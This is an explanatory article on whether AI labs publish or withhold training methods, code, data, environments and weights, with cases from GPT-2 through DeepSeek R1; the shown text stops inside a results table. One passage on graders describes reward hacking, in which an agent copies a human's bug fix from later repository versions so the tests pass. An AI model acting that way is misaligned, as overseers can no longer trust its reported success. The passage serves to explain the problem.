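# Publishing or withholding AI training methods, code, datasets and training environments

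## What can a lab publish or withhold?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train a model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on data or practice tasks the developer has chosen. A developer can share or withhold its knowledge of how to do this well. For most of the field's history, researchers have shared a great deal. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described a community that leaned strongly towards openness, with papers that offered anything from a rough outline of a design to full source code. A shared expectation about what researchers disclose, when and to whom, is called a publication norm. Such norms matter most at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them, because any rival can use a method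 that one of those developers publishes.

Much of the argument now concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that earn more reward. A language model by itself only continues a text. RL is the main technique for turning it into an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results.

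### The layers of disclosure

A lab can usually publish some parts of its work and withhold others. Brundage and colleagues observed that many groups release an algorithm's source code without the settings that make it work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the things a researcher can release separately: basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Training agents adds more items to this list, most importantly training environments (software in which an agent practises) and environment generators (pipelines, usually driven by language models, that produce such environments automatically).

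The table uses the example of a lab that has trained an agent to repair faulty software. It lists what the lab could disclose, roughly in order of how much work each disclosure saves a reader, from least to most.

| What the lab discloses | In the example | What a reader with this row and those above it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| That a result is possible | The agent repairs most bugs in a public test set | Find an approach that works, knowing only that one exists |
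| The general idea | RL on bugs whose repair a program can check | Turn the idea into a stable training procedure |
| The detailed method | Equations, reward rules, order of the training stages | Find the settings, write the software, collect the tasks |
| The settings | Learning rate, attempts per task, length limits | Write and debug the software, collect the tasks |
| The training code | Software that runs the attempts and updates the model | Collect the tasks |
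| The dataset | Thousands of bug reports with known repairs | Build surroundings in which an agent can work on them, and a way to score it |
| The training environments | Working copies of the faulty programs, with tools and tests | Run the training, and build harder tasks as the model improves |
| The environment generator | The pipeline that turns code into new environments | Pay for the generation and the training |
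| The weights | The trained agent itself | Pay for computers to run it |

A training recipe is the full set of choices someone needs to repeat a training run, including the method, settings, data and order of stages. A reader who has only the idea and the equations must find the settings by trial and error, and each trial takes computing time. They must also rebuild the software, write the tasks, and run into failures that the original team met but never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues write that the less a group shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to reach the same capability. This slows down both malicious users and ordinary research.

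The weights are hard to place in this order. They save nearly all the work for someone who wants to use the agent, but much less for a lab that wants to train a better one, because they reveal little about how the developer produced them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training recipe is public, so releasing a model and publishing a method are separate decisions. The top row of the table can also be more valuable than it looks, because a lab that knows a result is possible no longer risks paying for a search that cannot succeed.

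A lab also chooses when to release something and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separate these choices from the choice of what to release. For example, a lab could give its training environments to a few outside reviewers this year and to everyone in two years. They also point out that even in a field with strong norms of openness, few researchers publish the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication.

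### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

RL repeats a cycle of four steps. Barber and Denain's post for the research organisation Epoch AI is based on interviews with 18 people from AI labs and from companies that build environments. One of its examples is close to the lab in the table. The environment contains a repository of faulty code, an operating system, and tools for reading, editing and running the code.

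1. The training program gives the model a task: repair the fault so that a failing set of tests passes.
2. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task. In each one it opens files, changes code, runs it, sees the result and tries something else, perhaps for dozens of steps.
3. A grader, which is a program or a model that scores attempts, runs the tests. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
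4. The training program updates the weights, so that the model becomes more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well and less likely to act as it did in the others.

The cycle then repeats with new tasks. Unlike in earlier RL on language models, each attempt involves many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an episode in the earlier setting as one prompt and one response, and an episode in the agentic setting as a series of actions in an environment that changes as the agent acts and that it can only partly observe.

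The update needs a rule for how strongly each attempt should count. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The standard method before it trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops the second model and compares the attempts in a group with one another. The result for each attempt is its advantage:

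advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts the repair eight times and succeeds twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure. These add up to 1.5, and dividing by eight gives 0.1875, whose square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. A rarer success has a larger advantage, which would be +2.65 if only one attempt had succeeded. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the task.

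The training program then adjusts the model so that each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote in an attempt becomes more or less likely, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model, and its original form also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so in a successful forty-step repair the false starts get as much credit as the step that fixed the bug. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which requires another model to judge unfinished work.

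The rule has lasted. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) still sets it out in the same form.

### What the formula leaves out

A programmer can write the advantage rule in a few lines. *DeepSeekMath* gives the divisor only as "std", which leaves the reader to choose how to calculate the standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) specifies the version used above, which divides by the full group size. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give the two successes +1.62, a difference that hardly matters. Most of the work is in obtaining eight rewards worth learning from, which the formula takes as its starting point.

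If a model solves a task 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. With groups of 64, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, about 27% will still contain none. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Tasks become too easy as the model improves, so the lab needs a steady supply of them. The interviewees put the price at roughly $200 to $2,000 per task, so ten thousand tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million, excluding computing. Simple replicas of a website cost around $20,000, and one person mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. These prices are recollections from people in the trade, some of whom sell environments, and are best read as orders of magnitude.

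Graders are harder still. In the bug-repair example, an agent can sometimes look up later versions of the repository, find the human programmer's repair, and copy it, and the tests will pass. If one of the two successes was copied, the formula still gives it +1.73, the same as the genuine one, and the model learns to look for the answer. Earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

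A lab can also publish or withhold the infrastructure that runs its training environments. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training run with 8,192 attempts per round, 16 at each of 512 mathematics problems. Mathematics problems don't need a separate computing environment, but an agent repairing software needs its own isolated copy of the repository and operating system for each attempt. A software run of the same size would have to start, monitor and delete thousands of these copies per round.

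*DAPO* also shows how far the published equations alone can take a competent team. It began with plain GRPO on an open-weight model and scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. The team then made a series of changes:

- It stopped learning from attempts that ran into the length limit, which took the score to 36.
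- It raised the upper cap on probability changes from 0.2 to 0.28, for a score of 38.
- It added a graduated penalty for excessive length (41) and gave every token equal weight (42).
- It dropped problems on which all attempts had passed or all had failed, and reached 50.

The individual gains depend on the order in which the team added the changes, so none of them measures the effect of a single technique. *DAPO* infers from the initial shortfall, and from similar trouble elsewhere, that DeepSeek's report on its R1 model may have omitted critical details. The figures show only that the formula was insufficient for this team and that the team found the rest without DeepSeek's help.

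A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one specialised chip) to compare design choices. Performance was similar whether the advantage rule divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by that of the whole batch, or did not divide at all. A change in numerical precision made more difference. Labs usually generate attempts on one set of chips and update the model on another, and the software on the two sets computes slightly different probabilities. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision reduced this mismatch, and the pass rate at which training levels off rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues took this fix from a report by another developer, MiniMax. The valuable disclosure in this case was an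 engineering detail that a reader could not have guessed from the equations.

Both experiments used mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Training agents requires everything that training on such problems does, plus environments, so getting from the formula to a working run probably takes more work for agents, though neither paper measured this.

The short formula is still useful, because GRPO saved substantial memory and computing by removing the second model. An idea of this kind can be both valuable and very easy to pass on, which is part of why methods are hard to keep secret.

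### Which methods advance capability

The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their runs gives a fairly exact meaning to the phrase "capability-advancing method". With the model and the training data fixed, they describe the pass rate after an amount of computing *C* as

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

Here *C*mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. A training method advances capability if it raises the ceiling or gets the model to the same pass rate with less computing. The precision fix raised the ceiling. Many of the better-known refinements that Khatri and colleagues tested, including the choice of divisor, mostly affected efficiency.

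Practice is less clear-cut than the definition. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers use the same RL algorithms to improve instruction-following, ethical alignment and coding. If a developer replaces a grader that runs software tests with one that rewards refusing to help with a crime, the same training code makes the model more cautious instead of better at programming. Zhang and colleagues leave training for human values out of their survey, but they distinguish it by its purpose, since the algorithms are the same.

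Sorting methods by purpose does not always work either, because one method can improve both safety and capability. A method that teaches an agent to keep to its user's instructions over fifty steps makes the agent more obedient, but also more capable, since it can now finish long jobs that it used to spoil halfway. A grader that is harder to cheat likewise improves both. A lab that decided to publish its safety methods and withhold its capability methods would therefore have trouble classifying many of its papers.

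### Misuse and acceleration

One worry about publication is that a paper helps somebody misuse AI, for fraud or for an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe analyse this worry by asking whether a disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. They argue that the readers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. In computer security, disclosure often favours defence because a software maker can repair a flaw within weeks. But misuse of AI tends to exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publication would be a net loss for security in a significant fraction of cases. They set aside the wider benefits of open science and the structural risks of spreading a technology.

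The other worry, and the subject here, is acceleration. If a published method lets frontier developers build more powerful systems sooner, then safety researchers, legislators and everyone else have less time to prepare, even if every reader of the paper means well. Brundage and colleagues excluded from their study the danger that competing developers would race each other and cut corners on safety, but they called threats of that type real and urgent. The relevant quantity is the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier something happens because of a publication. If a rival would have found the same method independently three months later, publication sped that rival up by three months at most.

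People worried about misuse and people worried about acceleration can reach opposite conclusions about what to withhold. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to help less capable readers most, weights to help those who cannot pay for training, and scientific insight to help highly capable readers who would not quite have reached it alone. Someone worried about misuse will therefore want to withhold the code and weights, but may see little harm in a paper that explains the idea. Someone worried about acceleration will be most concerned about frontier labs, which have their own programmers and chips. The idea may be the most useful part of the release for these labs, unless they had already found it, in which case the paper mainly helps the labs behind them.

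## What do labs publish now, and why?

The largest American developers publish much less about training than they did in 2019. Several Chinese companies and a few non-profit groups have become more open, publishing reports from which a competent team can learn a good deal. Developers that withhold training details have mostly cited misuse, competition or a wish not to speed up the field, and it is often hard to tell which of these reasons led to the decision.

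### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI made its best-known early decision to withhold something because it feared misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, which came from 8 million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam.

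Rival frontier labs lost little when OpenAI withheld parts of GPT-2. They could still read that it was a larger version of OpenAI's previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and that OpenAI had trained it simply to predict the next word. OpenAI withheld the parts that would have saved work for less capable readers, as one would expect from a developer worried about misuse. It also said that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole, and it apparently saw that slowdown as a drawback.

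OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It expected some groups to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who did so first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. In May 2019 it adopted "staged release", publishing successively larger versions over several months and assessing each one. That month it released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because it judged that many groups could already train something similar. It also shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security.

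OpenAI soon knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model without waiting for its release, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither of whom had a background in language modelling, replicated it in August.

In November OpenAI released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone unnoticed (OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats). The replications are more informative, since they show that withholding the weights, code and data delayed two students by about six months once they had the paper and knew that the approach worked.

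### Three policies in early 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next four months, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each set out a more closed approach to publication, and they gave different reasons.

Google restricted publication for commercial reasons. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told staff they could publish their work only after Google had had a chance to use it in its products, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His department had put out nearly 500 studies since 2019. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* explained that Google was partly reacting to the concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The delay under such a rule depends on how soon a method goes into a product, and may last for years.

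Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined this research as work that makes AI better at any sort of task, including improvements to RL algorithms, so the policy covers training methods. For similar reasons, Anthropic did not release the first version of its model Claude after training it in spring 2022. It used the model for safety research and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

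The rule still allows Anthropic to publish a great deal of useful work. Anthropic put new algorithms for making models more helpful, honest and harmless into a separate category called "alignment capabilities". One example is Constitutional AI, a training method that reduces the need for human feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that these techniques are often economically valuable. How much Anthropic withholds under the rule therefore depends on how it classifies each project, which outsiders cannot see.

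Later the same month, OpenAI gave both kinds of reason for withholding details of GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains only a few sentences about how it built the model, a Transformer (the standard design for language models). OpenAI trained it to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then applied RL from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", the company withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

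This went much further than the decision on GPT-2, when OpenAI had published the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told the news site The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, and that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, it made no sense to give it away. But in early 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. The Decoder reported that, in the same discussion, a product manager said the company wanted to show more of its o-series models' reasoning but had to guard against competitors who might reverse-engineer it.

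### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). Staff found it particularly hard to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products, according to the summary of the report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

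How much an embargo achieves depends on how quickly rivals would find the method on their own. Suppose a rival would need eight months. If DeepMind publishes at once, it could save the rival up to eight months, but if it publishes after a six-month embargo, it could save the rival at most two. If the rival would need only four months, the embargoed paper arrives too late to help. A short embargo is therefore most effective for ideas that several labs are about to have, and least effective for really original ones.

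The reported obstacles to publishing papers about product weaknesses protect Google's reputation. A wish to slow the field or keep a technique from competitors would not explain them. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, objected more broadly, doubting that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules.

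### Does Anthropic's rule still hold?

Anthropic still had its statement on its website in July 2026. Outsiders can't easily check whether its researchers follow it, because the evidence would be papers that nobody outside the company has seen. The word "generally" in the statement also allows exceptions.

Anthropic's position has changed since it wrote the rule. In 2023 it said it had held back a model to avoid pushing the frontier. By April 2026, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), it had annual revenue of about $30 billion and a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. Anthropic now advances the frontier by building models, whatever it publishes. It also has a lead to protect, which gives it a commercial reason for the silence it adopted on grounds of safety. It does seem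 to consider trade secrets. In October, Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. None of this shows that the original reason was insincere, but Anthropic's silence about its methods is no longer much evidence of its motive.

### Has disclosure really fallen?

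The best-known measurement suggests that companies disclose less than they did in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover how they build a model, what the model is like and how people use it. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but close to the 37 of 2023. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Google's fell by only 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

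These figures make the trend look more precise than it is. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Six companies did not prepare their own reports, so the team gathered the information itself. Only 34 of the 100 indicators concern what goes into building a model, and most of those are about data and computing, so a company could publish an excellent new training algorithm and barely raise its score. Some reversals were clear, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing it had used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found that the most advanced models were the least transparent, but several of the transparency index's authors are also at Stanford, and the AI Index may rely partly on the same data.

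A team led by Stanford professor John Ioannidis found that 166 of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion had never led a published study, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The companies led about 950 of the roughly 919,000 AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers the team counted.

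The study measures academic publishing but is a poor measure of disclosure, because it counts preprints and journal articles but not the blog posts and technical reports in which companies usually describe new models. It also covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a report for the newspaper China Science Daily, quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. He thought it mattered little whether a company published in a journal or on a blog, as long as it released enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them.

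### The developers that publish more

Some developers do well by Ghosh's standard, and many of them are Chinese. *DAPO*, the ByteDance and Tsinghua paper that started from DeepSeek's algorithm, came with its training code and set of mathematics problems. In July 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of a model built for agents, with a long technical report, *Kimi K2*. The report describes how the company generated thousands of simulated tools and tasks for the model to practise on, but the company did not release the pipeline.

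The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes more than any of the large companies. Its OLMo project releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its models along with the final weights, so that other researchers can study how a model develops during training. *Olmo 3* came out in November 2025. The table compares these releases with the GPT-4 report. Pre-training is the early stage in which a model learns to predict text.

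| Layer | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | *DAPO* | *Kimi K2* | *Olmo 3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Two stages named, no details | Equations, with each change explained | Described, with equations | Described for every stage |
| Settings | None | Main settings | Detailed for pre-training, partial for RL | Detailed |
| Training code | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dataset | "Public" and "licensed" data, no more | Yes | Described, not released | Yes |
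| Training environments | None | Not needed for mathematics problems | Generator described, not released | Tasks and graders, mainly for mathematics, code and following instructions |
| Weights | No | Started from a model that was already public | Yes | Yes, including intermediate versions |

The approach in *Kimi K2* is fairly typical of the larger Chinese developers, which explain their methods and release their model weights but withhold their data and training environments. This pattern helps explain an odd result in the transparency index. Companies with open-weight models scored above average as a group, but three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, averaged only 30. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also have open models, averaged 81. Someone who downloads a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba can run it and read about the algorithm, but cannot repeat the training.

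The most complete disclosures also tend to come from developers with less to lose by publishing. *Olmo 3* was well behind the strongest closed models when Ai2 released it, and *DAPO* described a technique for one domain, not a commercial product. This openness helps researchers, but it doesn't show that a company with the leading model could disclose as much without losing too much to competitors.

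### The incentives

Researchers build their reputations on published work, so a lab that restricts publication has to offer them something else. Tighter publication rules may have hurt DeepMind's hiring. In 2022–23 its share of hires for research and advanced engineering jobs across Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 49%, but by 2025–26 it had dropped to 18.6%, according to figures that the data company Zeki gave to Nolan. Zeki's founder observed that the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

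The same figures give reason to doubt that publication was the main cause. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the latest year went to Anthropic, the one developer with a public rule against publishing capabilities research. Anthropic hired about 22 such people in 2025 for every one it lost. Current and former DeepMind staff mentioned better pay elsewhere, shares in companies about to go public, and low morale. Some scientists seem to mind losing the freedom to publish, but many will accept it for enough money or for work that interests them. By contrast, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is trying to get academics to stay out of the big companies and publish openly (Bratton, 2026, *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*).

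Publication can also make a company's claims more believable, since outsiders can test them. Investors seem not to care much. Ioannidis's team found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers. Business customers may care more. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, including IBM, the top scorer with 95, were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers. They did not test whether customers had demanded this.

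A company's other sources of income also affect what it publishes. People buy more computing when good models are free, so a company that rents out computers, as Alibaba does, can give away a model and earn money from those who run it. A developer that few foreign customers have heard of may also gain more from attention than it loses by revealing a method. A company that earns its money mainly by selling access to its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, has no such gain to offset its losses when a rival catches up.

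Legal protection does little to change this. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told 许 that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. The usual cautionary example is Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla pointed out in the same article that nobody paid Google for it.

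Copyright also gives developers a reason not to disclose their training data. A developer that lists its sources may give copyright owners evidence to use against it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. This legal risk could help explain why even companies that openly share their methods and weights say little about what they trained on.

Regulation pushes labs to disclose more, but so far mostly about things other than how they train their models. A law can, for example, require a developer to describe its risk tests without requiring it to reveal its reward rules. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the transparency index, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to information about how people may use the models.

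Safety is the hardest reason for outsiders to assess, because it so often favors the same decision as profit. OpenAI cited both in one sentence in 2023 and did not say which details it withheld for which reason. A developer could make a safety claim more credible by withholding something that would have been profitable to publish, or by publishing safety findings that embarrass it. The obstacles reported at DeepMind are a bad sign for the publication of such findings. Researchers also disagree about whether secrecy is safe. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that either open or secret research could speed up the development of models that raise serious safety problems.

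### What researchers and conferences expect

Most machine-learning researchers want methods to be public, but far fewer insist on releasing the trained model. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues invited 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take a survey. It ran in September and October 2019, during the staged release of GPT-2, and 524 people answered at least part of it. Some 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% thought they must always share the trained model. A majority (59%) supported review before publication for work with some chance of harmful effects.

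Most respondents would let a lab withhold the weights but would want it to publish the idea. These priorities fit the worry about misuse quite well but fit the worry about acceleration badly. The respondents may not have had acceleration in mind in 2019.

The survey has other limits. Only 17% of those contacted responded. The researchers contacted people who had published, so people who do secret work in companies were less likely to be asked. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release and before most of the policies described above. It's a good record of what the academic field expected before the labs began publishing less, but we can infer little from it about what lab staff think now.

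The Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, ran a project on publication norms that OpenAI took part in after the GPT-2 release. In 2021 the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations. The Partnership asked researchers to disclose more in their papers, including possible harmful consequences. It asked research leaders to look for such consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who identify them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider these consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that carry particular risks.

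These recommendations cover how to decide, not whether a lab should release its training code, and they have no force unless an employer or a conference adopts them.

NeurIPS has more leverage over its authors but makes limited use of it. On its 2025 checklist, authors had to state whether they had provided code and data, but they could answer "no". Reviewers could not reject a paper merely because the code was missing, unless the code was central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors did have to give others a reasonable way to reproduce or verify the main results, but a detailed description could be enough. A company can therefore present a training method at the conference without releasing its software. A developer that announces a model in a report on its own website doesn't have to fill in the checklist at all.

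## What happened after OpenAI hid its reasoning method and DeepSeek published one?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept nearly all of the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as o1 at mathematics and coding, and published its weights and training method. The two releases are fairly close to a natural experiment on publishing a training method, but the effect of publishing the method is hard to isolate because DeepSeek also released the model and let users see its reasoning, and each of the three helped other labs in a different way.

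| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | OpenAI develops the method under the name Strawberry |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini, and hides the method and the raw reasoning |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek shows R1-lite-preview, and Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 and announces o3, Google releases Gemini Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek releases V3 |
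| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1, and Moonshot AI releases Kimi k1.5 |
| Late January 2025 | OpenAI's chief research officer credits DeepSeek with independent discovery, while OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on its outputs |
| 17 September 2025 | Nature publishes a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper |

### What outsiders could learn from o1

OpenAI had the method for some time before anyone else could be sure it worked. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* is an interview with three of the people who worked on o1, which was codenamed Strawberry. OpenAI published evidence that the method worked in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which put o1 in the 89th percentile on the competitive-programming site Codeforces and among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI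 described the method only as a large-scale RL algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively.

The announcement also included two charts, which were probably more useful to a competitor than the text. One showed accuracy rising with the amount of RL, and the other showed it rising with the time the model spent thinking. Both plotted computing on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplied the amount of computing by the same factor. A rival could see that the approach worked and that more computing kept improving accuracy, at least over the range OpenAI had plotted.

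Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* described all this, together with a safety report and developer documentation, as a substantial amount of information. OpenAI charged customers for the hidden reasoning, and its documentation suggested they allow about 25,000 tokens for it, as Willison (2024) noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Outsiders therefore knew that the model reasoned in very long texts.

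OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding those texts. It wanted to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, which required leaving the reasoning unpolished, and it did not want to show users unpolished reasoning. It also cited "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on the reasoning it had paid to develop.

Outsiders still didn't know how OpenAI graded the model's attempts, whether it used a search procedure, what problems it trained on, or what settings it used. *o1 a technical primer* explored four hypotheses about how the model worked, and its author doubted that the training was as straightforward as the announcement suggested.

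The general idea of RL on chains of thought was not new, though. *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3* argued that it had been an obvious thing to try since 2022 or early 2023, and asked why no competitor had done it on a decent scale. DeepSeek had published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, with experiments on mathematics problems. o1 then showed that the idea was worth a large budget.

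### The first rivals

DeepSeek showed R1-lite-preview in November, a little over two months after o1-preview. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that it scored 52.5% on AIME problems and 91.6% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, while o1-preview scored 44.6% and 85.5%. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and its model led on only three of the six benchmarks it reported. A user quoted in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* tried the model for a day and found it level with o1-preview on school competition mathematics but noticeably weaker elsewhere.

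Alibaba and Google had also released reasoning models by the end of the year, and Synthesis AI described many other attempts to replicate o1. So at least three companies came close to matching o1-preview without knowing OpenAI's method. But OpenAI had described o1-preview as an early version, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, far above any of the November results.

DeepSeek matched that figure in January. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so neither company could have built its model from the other's paper.

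### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had trained to predict text. It first applied RL to this model without showing it any worked examples. The model attempted problems with known answers and received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek used GRPO to update the model based on these rewards, producing R1-Zero.

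DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in Nature, reports that R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer during training and that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged only after about 8,000 updates. Few other groups would have trained long enough to see this. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), whose author worked on the Tülu 3 models at Ai2, noted that his team had normally run RL for only hundreds of updates.

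R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use, and it sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of an answer. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in four further stages:

1. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base to imitate them. DeepSeek calls this the cold start.
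2. It ran RL on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer a large set of problems several times and kept the correct, readable answers. This gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained V3-Base on all of them.
4. It ran RL once more on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary requests, using separate models to score helpfulness and harmlessness.

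DeepSeek's results give some idea of what each part contributed. V3 in the table is the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base. OpenAI reported the o1 figures itself.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
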